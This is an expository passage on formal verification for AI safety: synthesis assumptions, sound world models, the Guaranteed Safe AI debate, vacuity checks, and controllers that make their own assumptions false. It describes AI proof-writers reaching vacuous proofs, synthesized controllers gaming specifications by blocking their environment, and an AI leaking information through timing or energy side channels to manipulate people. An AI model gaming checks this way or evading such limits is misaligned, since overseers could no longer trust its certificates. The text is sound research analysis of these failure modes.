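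Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on every graph. Chatterjee and colleagues instead compute a set from which no move can be dropped. Their algorithm starts with every environment move marked as fair, then goes through them one by one and unmarks a move only if the remaining ones still suffice. For the example with requests and cancellations, it finds an assumption weaker than both G ¬cancel and GF ¬cancel, though not the weakest possible. They could not write this assumption as an LTL formula, so they give it as an automaton. A designer has to work out what the automaton means before she can check whether the assumption is true of her hardware.

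Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, repair specifications automatically with readable formulas. A synthesis tool computes a counter-strategy, and their program derives formulas that are true whenever the environment follows it, using variables that the designer selects. The negation of each formula is a candidate assumption, because adding it rules out that counter-strategy. The program discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, since contradictory assumptions would make any specification realizable. If the specification is still unrealizable, the program repeats the process with a new counter-strategy, up to a depth that the designer sets. In their example, a signal that clears requests plays the part of cancel, and the system must also issue a valid grant infinitely often. The first counter-strategy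 keeps the request and clear signals high forever. One candidate assumption is that the request signal goes low infinitely often. This rules out the first counter-strategy but leaves the real obstacle, the clear signal, unconstrained, so the next counter-strategy varies the request signal and still keeps clear high.

### Chosen because the proof succeeds

Neither method uses data about the place where the system will run. Suppose two factories order the circuit with req, cancel and grant. In the first, an operator cancels by pressing a button and then lets go. In the second, the cancel signal comes from a sensor that sometimes sticks high permanently. The algorithm computes the same assumption for both factories because it starts from the same specification, but in the second factory the assumption may well be false. The computed assumption is therefore no evidence about which kind of factory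 the circuit is in.

The same goes for a designer who adds assumptions by hand until the tool finds a controller. She has selected them because they make the proof succeed. The tool also detects only assumptions that are too weak. If an assumption is too weak, as G(req → F ¬cancel) was, the specification stays unrealizable and she finds out immediately. An assumption that is too strong for the real environment makes the controller easier to find, and the tool reports no error.

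Assumptions added to make a proof possible may well be true. Alur and colleagues point out that designers tend to have only a rough model of the environment at this stage and easily miss assumptions. A designer who sees a counter-strategy in which someone holds the cancel button down forever may realize that she forgot to write down that people let go of buttons. Alur and colleagues also expect her to check each candidate assumption against what she intends. But then she believes the assumption because of what she knows about buttons, and the success of the proof gives her no further reason to believe it.

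### A world model wide enough to be true

The designer of a world model for an AI system can avoid false assumptions by making the model allow more behaviors. Let E be the set of behaviors the real environment can show, and M the set the model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if E ⊆ M. In that case, a proof that covers every behavior in M also covers every behavior in E, and the right-hand side of the bound P(Gua fails) ≤ P(Ass fails) is zero.

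The cost is that the proof has to cover all the extra behaviors as well. Consider a self-driving car that passes people standing one meter from its path. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that it can only brake, that it reacts instantly, and that it slows by 5 meters per second every second. From a speed of v meters per second it stops in v/5 seconds. Someone who moves at up to u meters per second needs at least 1/u seconds to get in front of it. The car is certain to have stopped by then if v/5 ≤ 1/u, or

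v ≤ 5/u

At any higher speed, some badly timed step ends in a collision.

| Fastest movement that the model allows | Highest speed with a proof |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s, a slow walk | 18 km/h |
| 2 m/s, a very brisk walk | 9 km/h |
| 5 m/s, a run | 3.6 km/h |

A model that allows for running children is much more accurate than one that allows only for a slow walk, but it supports a proof only for a car slower than most pedestrians. If the specification also requires the car to travel at 30 km/h, no controller can satisfy it in this model. The designer can still get a proof at that speed by assuming that nobody steps out at more than 0.6 meters per second, less than half of normal walking speed. Like G ¬cancel, this assumption is convenient because it rules out the behavior that makes the specification unrealizable.

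Human drivers pass people at 30 km/h because people rarely step out without looking. A probabilistic model can represent how rarely this happens and might support a useful bound on the risk. The designer then has to justify the probability that someone steps out, which requires data from real streets.

Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a range of behaviors for each person, which is a nondeterministic model and needs no such probabilities. But somebody still has to choose the range, and the car example shows how much depends on that choice. When a verifier rejects an AI system, the developer can improve the system or narrow the model. Narrowing the model will often take less work, and the verifier can't detect when she has narrowed it too far.

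### The dispute over feasibility

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argues that developers can find models that are both wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Its main point is that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a proof may only need a model to show that a temperature is below 50 degrees, without predicting its exact value.

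Ammann's most ambitious example is a guarantee that a virus cannot infect humans. Predicting the full course of an infection would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. She argues that it is enough to model whether any pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus into the cell. Each calculation needs to cover only a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometers. The check would be conservative, so it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

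Refusing every sequence whose protein binds to human cells would also block many useful drugs. Ammann therefore next suggests building up a collection of antibodies that neutralize the dangerous proteins, and refusing only the sequences for which no antibody works. Clinics would make the antibodies on the spot when monitoring detected a threat. This rule blocks far less, but it is safe only if the antibodies work in patients and the clinics make them in time, assumptions that outright refusal did not need. Ammann says all this is too hard for current capabilities and offers it as an illustration.

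Even the stricter check covers only the harm it models. The model allows for a wide range of ways proteins might bind but is quite narrow in other respects. A virus that destroys crops would pass, and so might one that cannot yet infect people but could after a few mutations.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a proof relative to a world model moves the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, would rather spend that effort listing the threats directly and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem. He says that proving synthesized DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and mentions recently discovered RNA in the human gut that folds itself into rectangles for no known reason.

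He raised this objection against Tegmark and Omohundro, but it mostly doesn't apply to their gatekeeper, because a machine that compares orders with an approved list doesn't need to model biology. It is a better objection to Ammann's protein check, because a model can allow for uncertainty about a known interaction much more easily than for molecules and mechanisms that nobody has discovered.

In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds went further and called the claim that "non-vacuous sound (over)approximations are feasible" risible. The copy of that discussion omits the commenters' names, but the same comment appears at the top of the page *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*. By "non-vacuous" he presumably means narrow enough to prove something worth having, which is looser than the technical meaning in synthesis. He gives no argument in the comment, and the statement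 is too strong as a general one. For example, the limit on how fast a pedestrian can move is a sound over-approximation that a slow car could use.

His other complaint in the same comment is harder to answer. He says that advocates defend the approach's feasibility by talking about closed, well-understood domains, but defend its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann accepts much of the first point. She recommends the approach for systems like electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain to specify safety in. She replies to the second point that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would already reduce the danger from hostile people and AI systems. That is a reasonable case for the work, though it leaves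 out many of the systems people use every day.

Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no one has proved that today's DNA synthesis machines cannot make smallpox or that drones cannot crash. He argues that such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even without any worry about AI, so if they were remotely practical, we should be able to think of several real ones. This is fair evidence about what has been practical so far. Ammann answers that AI is changing how much work such proofs take. She expects AI assistants to help experts write formal models, suggest changes and produce counterexamples that expose gaps, while the models stay readable enough for people to audit.

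In a passage that Ammann quotes, Dickson doubts that this will come soon enough, because many of the greatest difficulties lie in modeling and specification rather than in proving. Faster proof search with AI makes it easier to discover which assumptions would be sufficient, and so easier to end up with convenient ones. An AI assistant that points out real behaviors missing from M would address the harder question of whether E ⊆ M, provided that it knows about those behaviors.

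The two sides are furthest apart on human psychology. Ammann wants to contain, among other dangers, an AI system that can exploit the psychology of the people who talk to it. A commenter under her post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another proposed one, apparently not entirely in earnest, in which people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than N bits of information. The post already sketches a way to limit an AI system to one bit per use, by having it either give an answer that is provably the only correct one or decline to answer. Each person could then use the system at most N times.

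The same commenter lists several problems. An AI system could leak more information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. A thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year, so N would have to depend on the period. Nobody knows a good value for N. With N = 20 the assumption is quite plausible, but each person gets only 20 answers, and one paragraph of ordinary advice contains far more than 20 bits.

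## Guarantees that are satisfied vacuously

If a model of human psychology allows for almost any kind of influence, we can prove very little about an AI system that talks to people. If the model allows for hardly any influence, a safety proof may succeed for every AI system, including a dangerous one. Researchers in formal methods call such a result vacuous satisfaction, meaning that a system satisfies a specification but some part of the specification plays no role in this. The proof is correct and the tool reports success, but the result gives less assurance than it appears to, and sometimes none.

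### Four ways to pass

| What goes wrong | Ass | Gua |
|---|---|---|
| The triggering condition never arises | G ¬r1 | G(r1 → F g1) |
| The assumptions contradict one another | F r1 ∧ G(r1 → X r1) ∧ GF ¬r1 | G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2) |
| The assumptions already contain the guarantee | G(make(s) → s ∈ L) | G(make(s) → s ∈ L) |
| Part of the specification does no work | none | G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant) |

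If client 1 never requests the resource, an arbiter with no connection to client 1 satisfies G(r1 → F g1). Beatty and Bryant called this antecedent failure in 1994, the antecedent being the "if" part of the formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that the environment alone then ensures the property, so it holds for any system in that environment. A system can also keep the antecedent false by its own behavior. The gatekeeper that refuses every order for DNA does this, because the machine then never makes anything.

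Each of the contradictory assumptions looks reasonable on its own. The first is that client 1 eventually raises its request signal, the second is that the signal stays high once raised, and the third is that the signal goes low infinitely often. The designer meant the signal to stay high until the arbiter grants the request, but left out the condition about the grant. As written, the signal can never go low after the first request, so no trace satisfies all three assumptions. An arbiter therefore counts as correct even if it gives both clients the resource at every step.

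The gatekeeper's proof needs some assumption about make(s). If an engineer assumes outright that the machine makes only approved sequences, the guarantee follows immediately and the gatekeeper can release anything. Nobody is likely to write this as a single assumption, but several assumptions can jointly imply the guarantee, which is much easier to miss.

The last example comes from *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues. The example's two formulas together are equivalent to GF grant, so the busy signal is irrelevant. The guarantee still excludes some systems, such as one that never grants anything. But the designer presumably mentioned busy for a reason, which the formulas don't capture.

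These cases overlap. For example, G ¬r1 implies G(r1 → F g1), and contradictory assumptions imply every guarantee. But they need different repairs, because a missing trigger may only mean that the designer's model of the client is incomplete, while contradictory assumptions cannot all hold in any environment.

"Vacuous" has another meaning in learning theory, where it describes a bound too loose to exclude anything, such as a proof that a classifier gets at most 170% of new cases wrong. The lower bound 1 − nε on the probability that an AI system stays safe for n steps is vacuous in this sense once it reaches zero. Readers can see from the number that such a bound is useless, but vacuous satisfaction is harder to notice because the tool's output looks the same as for a meaningful proof. Even a guarantee with the tightest possible bound can be satisfied vacuously. For example, a verifier can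 prove that the probability of a violation is zero in a model where nothing can go wrong.

### Changing the formula and checking again

To detect vacuity, a tool makes part of the formula harder to satisfy and checks the system again. For G(r1 → F g1) there are two obvious changes:

- Replace r1 with "true". The formula becomes GF g1, so client 1 must keep getting grants whether or not it asks.
- Replace g1 with "false". The formula becomes G ¬r1, so client 1 must never ask.

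In general, the tool replaces a part with "false" if it is under an even number of negations and with "true" if it is under an odd number. The "if" side of an implication counts as negated. The new formula always implies the old one. If the system also satisfies the new formula, the replaced part did not affect whether the system satisfied the old one.

The arbiter that ignores requests and alternates its grants forever satisfies GF g1, so the check flags r1 as irrelevant. For a more responsive arbiter, GF g1 fails and the tool returns a counterexample, a trace on which the grants to client 1 eventually stop. The specification allows this only because the requests have stopped too. Researchers call such a trace an interesting witness, and it shows a designer how the request signal makes a difference.

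Replacing part of a formula with a constant works less well when that part occurs several times, because the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy may change from step to step. A common alternative is to replace every occurrence with a new variable x and require the formula to hold for every sequence of values of x. Researchers still disagree about the best definition of vacuity. Under an early one, "if p is true now, it stays true at the next step" could be vacuous in one model and meaningful in another that differs only by an unrelated extra signal.

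In synthesis there is no system to check at first, only a specification. Fisman and colleagues therefore compare the specification with its own stricter version. A formula φ is inherently vacuous if it has some part ψ for which

φ ≡ ∀x. φ[ψ ← x]

where φ[ψ ← x] is φ with x in place of ψ. For example, F(grant ∨ fail) ∨ X fail is inherently vacuous. A failure at the next step is already a failure at some point, so the part after the second "or" adds nothing.

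They prove that a formula is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. One direction follows immediately from the definition. For the other, suppose that every system satisfying φ does so vacuously, but that for each part ψᵢ there is a system Kᵢ that satisfies φ and in which ψᵢ matters. These systems can be combined into one that can start as any of them. The combined system also satisfies φ, so some part ψⱼ does not matter in it. But then ψⱼ does not matter in Kⱼ either, a contradiction. The argument relies on systems that can behave in more than one way, so it fails for systems with only a single possible run.

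In the worst case, the check is no harder than the basic checks that designers already run. For closed systems it takes polynomial space, as satisfiability does, and for open systems it takes doubly exponential time, as realizability does. Fisman and colleagues wrote that realizability was the only sanity check then in use for specifications of open systems. A realizability check can't detect contradictory assumptions, because they make any specification realizable. Fisman and colleagues also describe an earlier project, PROSYD, that additionally checked whether the assumptions were consistent and whether they implied any of the guarantees.

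### How often specifications pass vacuously

The best-known figure comes from hardware verification, where Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* quotes them as saying that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, its specification or the environment. The figure reflects one laboratory's experience with first runs, so it is not an estimate of the share of vacuous specifications in finished designs.

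*Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) applied such a check to a circuit that multiplies floating-point numbers. The circuit satisfied a property requiring that if an operation starts with two inputs in a permitted format, the output is in a permitted format too. Purandare and Somenzi then tried 24 replacements of individual parts of the formula, each of which made it stricter, and the circuit still satisfied 20 of the resulting formulas. When they looked into why, they found that the model of the environment never assigned a value to the start signal, one of the multiplier's inputs, and that an overflow could corrupt the highest bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was in a permitted format whatever the inputs were, so the "if" part of the property was redundant.

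IBM's earlier check reported no problems with this multiplier because it replaced only one part of each formula, and the change was so drastic that the stricter formula nearly always failed. The finer check, however, also flags harmless redundancy. In a model of the dining philosophers problem, it reported a vacuous pass merely because the rule against sharing a chopstick had a shorter equivalent form. Purandare and Somenzi regard that report as noise but think the finer check is worth using despite it.

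Ben-David, Copty and colleagues observe in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not consider every vacuity in real applications a problem, and that they may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some results highly informative and others meaningless. These observations conflict with IBM's claim that vacuity "always" indicates a problem. The difference in method probably explains part of the conflict, because a check like IBM's, which makes one drastic change per formula, will mostly catch serious cases.

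For synthesis, the evidence comes from specifications in the research literature. In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) searched GR(1) benchmarks for vacuities, which are elements that can be removed without changing what the specification means, and found that they were common. Removing them sometimes made synthesis much faster. Their tool also computes a vacuity core, the other parts of the specification that make an element redundant. Much of this redundancy may be harmless, since a formula implied by the others doesn't weaken the guarantee. It may still indicate a mistake if the designer thought the formula added something.

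An unnecessary assumption can do more damage. Suppose a designer specifies the arbiter without an access signal and adds the assumption G(¬r1 ∨ ¬r2), which means the two clients never make requests at the same time. The arbiter doesn't need this assumption, but with it, the synthesis tool may return a controller that behaves arbitrarily after the first simultaneous request. A check for inherent vacuity does not flag the assumption, because removing it changes what the specification allows. The designer has to remove it and test whether the specification is still realizable.

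*Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* automates this test. It reduces the assumptions to a core in which dropping any one would make the specification unrealizable. Unnecessary assumptions were "highly prevalent" in benchmarks from the literature. The paper describes controllers synthesized with them as correct but "inflexible and fragile", because they satisfy the guarantees only in very specific environments. Removing the unnecessary assumptions produced controllers that worked in more environments and, in almost all cases, reduced total synthesis time.

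### Synthesizing a less vacuous system

Even a good specification can have a disappointing solution. Given mutual exclusion and the two response formulas, a synthesis tool called PARTY first returns the smallest arbiter, which has two states and alternates the grants. The designer could add formulas against unrequested grants. An extension of PARTY tries to make this unnecessary by looking for an arbiter that satisfies the original formulas non-vacuously. If φ is the original specification, it searches for a system that satisfies

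A φ ∧ E ¬φ₁ ∧ E ¬φ₂

where A means "on every trace", E means "on some trace", and φ₁ and φ₂ are the response formulas made stricter by replacing r1 and r2 with "true". The system must therefore have at least one trace on which the grants to client 1 eventually stop, and at least one on which the grants to client 2 do. LTL cannot express this, because an LTL specification constrains each trace separately and cannot require that a certain trace exist.

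The first arbiter that PARTY finds this way is only a partial improvement, because it keeps giving grants to client 2 even when neither client makes requests. The tool can compare two systems by the input sequences that produce interesting witnesses. One system is less vacuous than another if it has all of the other's such sequences and at least one more. After further rounds, PARTY reaches a four-state arbiter that stops giving grants to a client whenever that client's requests stop for good. No arbiter can do better by this measure, because the grants must continue if the requests do.

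Some specifications have no best system. One example is G r → F g, which requires a grant at some point if the request stays up forever. A system can wait k steps and give a grant only if the request has been up the whole time. A system that waits k + 1 steps is less vacuous, because it also withholds the grant when the request goes low just before the last step of the wait. Any finite wait can be improved in this way, but a system that waited forever would violate the specification. The example also casts some doubt on the measure, since each "better" system makes the client wait longer.

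In other cases, several systems are equally good and cannot be compared. Suppose that a request at step 0 requires both g1 and g2 at step 1, and that at least one of them must be on at step 1 in any case:

- r → X g1
- r → X g2
- X(g1 ∨ g2)

To show that the request matters for g1, the system has to leave g1 off when there is no request, and then g2 must be on. To show that it matters for g2, the system has to leave g2 off instead, and then g1 must be on. It can leave only one off on any one input sequence, so the designer has to choose which, much as she had to choose between two assumptions when there was no weakest one.

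PARTY's developers tested the idea on three small arbiters with published specifications. They deleted parts of each specification, ran the extended tool on the rest, and checked the resulting system against the full specification. In all three cases, the system satisfied the deleted parts after one to four rounds. This is encouraging, but the test favored the method. In one arbiter, for example, the deleted formulas ruled out unnecessary grants, which a search for less vacuous systems tends to remove anyway. The developers stress that such recovery is not guaranteed. The search was also slower on average than ordinary synthesis, and the developers had no industrial users to help them test whether the systems were closer to what people wanted.

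### When an AI system writes the specification

Some of the AI assistants that Ammann expects to help with formal models will presumably also write the proofs, which makes vacuity a more serious concern. A contradictory assumption is often the quickest way to get a proof, and a program that proposes specifications and proofs until the verifier accepts one will stop at a vacuous success if it finds that first, even if the program isn't deceptive.

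Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, part of the documentation for a commercial verification tool, gives a minimal example in which a rule requires its input x to differ from itself and then asserts "false". No input meets the requirement, so the tool never reaches the assertion and reports the rule as proven. A person would notice this immediately, but vacuity in real specifications often arises from combinations of requirements, as Certora's *Checking Specifications* points out. In one of its examples, a harmless-looking line in the specification fails on every run because of a condition in the program under test. A reviewer who reads only the specification would miss the conflict.

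Certora detects vacuous proofs by adding the assertion "false" to the end of every rule. If the tool can still prove the rule, no input reaches the end of it, and the original proof was vacuous. An AI system's work can go through the same check automatically and with little effort. But a rule passes the check if even one input reaches all its assertions. For example, if someone adds the requirement that x equal 7, the rule still passes, although the proof now covers only one input.

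Certora's documentation describes another form of vacuity, in which an assertion is true whatever the program does. Appending "false" does not expose it. The documentation also warns that the check is not a good measure of how much a specification covers, and it refers users to mutation testing, in which the tool deliberately breaks the program and leaves the specification unchanged. If a rule still passes, it was not testing the part that broke.

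### A world model in which nothing can go wrong

The gatekeeper for the DNA synthesizer can show what both kinds of test are worth for a world model. Let make be true when the machine makes the sequence on order, and harmless be true when that sequence is harmless. The guarantee is

G(make → harmless)

Suppose an engineer builds the world model from the records of a laboratory that has ordered only harmless sequences. The model contains no harmful sequences, so every order in it is harmless at every step. The verifier will then certify any gatekeeper, even one that releases every order, no matter which AI system places the orders.

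The certificate is supposed to cover every AI system, but not every gatekeeper. A vacuity check would catch this error. Replacing make with "true" gives G harmless, which also holds in the model, so the tool reports that the machine's behavior makes no difference. Mutation testing would catch it too. The engineer can swap the gatekeeper for one that releases everything, and if the proof still succeeds, the safety comes from the model alone. For an AI system certified directly, without a gatekeeper, the corresponding test is to replace the system with one that acts arbitrarily.

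Now suppose the engineer adds one dangerous virus to the model, and the gatekeeper refuses to release it. On a trace where a customer orders the virus, harmless is false and the machine makes nothing. G harmless fails on this trace, which is therefore the interesting witness that the vacuity check requires. A gatekeeper that releases everything now fails verification. The model passes both tests but still leaves out every other harmful sequence, so a gatekeeper that refuses only this virus would receive the same certificate.

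So these tests can detect a model that contains no dangers, but a model with just one danger passes them. Somebody has to compare the model with the world to find the dangers it omits.

The tests also give no evidence that an assumption is true. The gatekeeper's proof assumes that its stored copy always matches the approved list. If the regulator removes a sequence and the copy changes a day later, the assumption is false for that day. No vacuity check detects this, because the assumption is consistent with the others and the proof needs it. An assumption's truth matters most when the proof needs it. If a verifier could complete the proof for the same gatekeeper without this assumption, a mismatch between the two lists would not affect the guarantee.

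A check for contradictory assumptions also misses a problem specific to systems that act on their environment. The check passes if at least one trace satisfies all the assumptions, even if the controller can prevent every such trace from occurring.

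## Systems that make their own assumptions false

A controller can prevent such traces because assumptions often depend on its outputs as well as the environment's inputs. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a team's owners that the team will win if no player is injured during the match. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Ass → Gua is true in both cases, so a synthesis algorithm may choose either.

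### A system that never grants

The first formal example in their 2014 paper has one client, which makes requests with the signal r, and a system that grants them with g:

- Assumption GF r: the client makes infinitely many requests.
- Assumption G(r → X(¬r W g)): after a request, the client makes no further request until it has a grant.
- Guarantee G(r → X g): a grant comes one step after every request.

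The designer wants a system that grants one step after each request, but a system that keeps g low forever also satisfies Ass → Gua. Suppose the client makes a request at step 0. From step 1 on, the second assumption forbids another request until a grant comes. Since no grant comes, the client either makes no further requests, which makes GF r false, or makes another, which makes the second assumption false. Ass is false in both cases, so the implication holds.

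| What the client does | Assumption that fails | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a request | GF r | holds |
| Makes one request and waits | GF r | fails |
| Makes a request and repeats it without a grant | G(r → X(¬r W g)) | fails |

Ass fails on every trace this system can produce, so the system counts as correct. The assumptions don't contradict each other, since a client that gets its grants promptly can satisfy both forever.

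Deleting both assumptions would repair this specification, because a system can issue a grant one step after each request whatever the client does. This repair doesn't work when the guarantee depends on the assumption, as it did for the arbiter with an access signal.

Bloem and colleagues accept that the designer may intend a system to make its own assumptions false if the environment is an opponent. But the environment of one component is often the rest of the same product. The designer then wants the components to work together so that both the assumptions and the guarantees hold.

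### Strict implication

GR(1) tools reject the system that never grants because they use a stricter form of implication. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) defines it as ordinary implication plus the condition that no safety guarantee may fail before a safety assumption has failed.

In the example, suppose the client makes a request at step 0 and lowers r at step 1. The system gives no grant at step 1, so the guarantee G(r → X g) fails there. This guarantee is a safety property, so the further condition applies. The second assumption is also a safety property, and it still holds. GF r is a liveness property, so it can't fail at any one step. The system therefore loses, because it violated a safety guarantee while the client still satisfied the safety assumptions.

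Suppose the designer relaxes the guarantee to G(r → F g), so that the grant may come at any later time. This is a liveness property, so the further condition no longer applies and only the ordinary implication remains. A system that never grants still satisfies that implication. A tool that had to return a system that grants requests under the tight deadline may therefore now return one that never grants anything.

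### Robots that block their environment

Ehlers and colleagues describe a robot that has to patrol two rooms connected by a door. Write open for "the door is open" and inside for "the robot is standing just inside the door". The designer makes two assumptions:

- GF open: the door is open infinitely often.
- G((inside ∧ ¬open) → X ¬open): a closed door does not open while the robot stands just inside it.

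Both assumptions are sensible, and the specification is unrealizable without the first, GF open. But the robot can walk up to the closed door and stand there forever. The second assumption then requires the door to stay closed, so GF open fails and the robot no longer has to patrol. Strict implication doesn't prevent this, because the requirement to keep visiting both rooms is a liveness property.

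The designer could change the first assumption to GF(open ∨ inside), which allows the door to stay closed while the robot stands there. Standing at the door would then no longer violate the assumption, so the robot would still have to patrol. Ehlers and colleagues agree that an exception like this solves the problem for the door, but they object that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that a designer who has to find them all loses much of the benefit of automatic synthesis.

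A synthesized controller has made one of its own assumptions false on a physical robot. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports that a forklift running the controller sometimes stopped and never moved again. The specification assumed that the forklift's station sensor reading does not change while the forklift stands still, and that if the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station. The controller drove forward at a station and, if the sensor still detected the station at the next step, stopped forever. Under the first assumption, the reading then could not change, so the second assumption failed.

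The standard GR(1) algorithm explicitly allows a system to make its own assumptions false. Each move of the resulting controller reaches the current goal, makes progress toward it, or keeps the environment from satisfying one of the liveness assumptions.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found the same behavior in a maze with two rows of three cells. One robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and another is assumed to keep visiting the other two. Both have to pass through the middle column, and they can't occupy the same cell. The obvious solution is for each robot to wait until the other is out of the way. But in the strategy produced by slugs, a widely used synthesis tool, the first robot waits until the other has moved to the upper part of the maze, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever.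 The other robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption fails. If the other robot doesn't start moving right away, the first one stays in the middle column instead. In both cases, neither robot keeps visiting both of its corners.

Ehlers and colleagues synthesized a controller for a robot in a larger workspace of 15 by 8 cells, where it must avoid a moving obstacle, which could be a person. They assumed that the obstacle eventually moves away if it and the robot stay next to each other for a long time. When the obstacle was in a corner and the robot was not already very close to its goal, the robot sometimes went to trap the obstacle there.

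### Well-separated specifications

Klein and Pnueli introduced the term "well-separated" for environments in which the system cannot force the assumptions to fail. Regardless of its guarantees, a specification is non-well-separated if some run can reach a point from which the system has a strategy that makes the assumptions fail whatever inputs follow.

Checking whether a system can make its own assumptions false requires only a small change to the synthesis problem. *Realizability Is Not Enough* describes a check that removes the system's initial and safety guarantees, replaces its liveness guarantees with the impossible GF false, and runs the ordinary GR(1) algorithm. The system can then win only by making the assumptions fail. If it can win from at least one position that a run can reach, the specification is non-well-separated. The paper's tool can also reduce the assumptions to a minimal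 set responsible for the problem.

The client that waits for grants fails this check because a system can win by keeping g low. The arbiter's assumption GF a passes because only the environment controls the access signal. But the client's specification with the tight deadline also fails, even though strict implication already rules out the exploit there. Failing the check is therefore a reason to inspect the specification, but the controller may still be good.

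Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran such a check on 79 specifications and describe non-well-separation as "a common problem". Some of the specifications are revisions of others, so they are not 79 independent designs. The results also don't show how many of the affected specifications would have led to a controller that blocks its environment, since a tool may return a well-behaved controller even when a worse one is available.

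The problem still occurs in supervisors for robots, which start one action at a time and react to its success or failure. *Realizability Is Not Enough* tested several ways of specifying these supervisors, in settings ranging from a coffee maker to a quadcopter. Some specifications contained both a fairness assumption about repeated attempts and a memory of which completions were still outstanding. These specifications could be realizable and still produce supervisors that entered a cycle from which they could never reach their goal.

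A supervisor could exploit such an assumption by starting the coffee grinder once, seeing it fail and never trying again. The expected success would then never be reported, because an idle grinder reports nothing. The developers therefore inspect each synthesized supervisor and refuse to deploy it if the goal has become unreachable. They use the well-separation check only for diagnosis. They note that their inspection doesn't establish that the environment can still satisfy its assumptions.

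### Assumptions that the environment can keep

A designer can address the problem by restricting which assumptions are allowed. In 2008, Chatterjee and colleagues required that an assumption be realizable for the environment, so that the system can't trivially falsify it. The assumption F out, where out is an output of the system, fails this test because the system can falsify it by never raising out, which satisfies F out → φ for any φ.

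Bloem and colleagues call the same idea assumption compatibility, which they take from earlier work on event-based models. The environment must be able to satisfy Ass whatever the system does. A tool can check this by solving the synthesis game with the roles swapped. The client's two assumptions fail this check because no client can satisfy both against a system that never grants. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong because it rejects assumptions that depend on a minimum of cooperation from the system, as many realistic ones do.

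Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, build the condition into the definition. For them, an assumption is a non-empty set of environment strategies, where a strategy determines what the environment does in response to everything the system has done so far. A formula ω counts as an assumption only if at least one environment strategy satisfies ω against every possible system. The system then has to reach its goal γ against each of the strategies that do so:

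for every environment strategy e that guarantees ω, the trace of f against e satisfies γ.

The system cannot avoid having to meet its goal by making ω false, because these environment strategies ensure that ω holds whatever the system does. Checking whether an LTL formula is an assumption in this sense is about as hard as synthesis, since both problems are complete for doubly exponential time.

Aminof and colleagues also show that some strategies succeed under their definition but not under the implication ω → γ. In their example, the environment chooses y and then the system chooses x. The assumption is y → x and the goal is y → ¬x. An environment that guarantees the assumption must keep y false at the first step, because the system might choose x false. The goal then holds whatever the system does. A system that always makes x true therefore succeeds under their definition, but it violates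 the implication if the environment makes y true. If ω is a proper assumption, a strategy for the new problem exists exactly when one exists for ω → γ. Every strategy for the implication also solves the new problem, so designers can keep using existing synthesis algorithms.

The definition still leaves a gap. Suppose the door in the robot example starts open. An environment that never closes it satisfies both assumptions whatever the robot does, so the assumptions are acceptable under the definition. But people in a real building close doors, and once the door is closed with the robot just inside, the robot can keep it closed forever. The specification is non-well-separated because the robot can force a violation from this later position, although not from the start. A solution as Aminof and colleagues define it gives no guarantee in a building where this can happen.

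### Controllers that leave the environment a way out

The alternative is to leave the assumptions alone and restrict the controller. Majumdar and colleagues require the controller to be non-conflicting: after every finite beginning of a run, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions. If L(f) is the set of traces that a controller f can produce, L(Ass) the set of traces that satisfy the liveness assumptions, and pfx(L) the set of finite beginnings of traces in L, the condition is

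pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(Ass))

Under this condition, a robot may wait at the closed door for a while, but it must eventually step back so that the door can open. In the maze, Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm finds the solution in which the two robots take turns.

The condition can't be written as another GR(1) formula because it isn't a property of single traces. If the other robot stays in its corner forever in one trace, it may have been free to leave, or the first robot may have been ready to block it whenever it tried. We can only tell which by looking at what the controller would do on other traces. The algorithm therefore needs one more level of nested computation than ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but its running time still grows with the square of the number of states in the game.

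Ehlers and colleagues call a controller cooperative if, from each of its states, some continuation satisfies both the assumptions and the guarantees. Their method has the same complexity as ordinary GR(1) synthesis, and they found it practical on a complex delivery task. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesize kind controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when they could. It also gives faster ways to detect non-well-separation.

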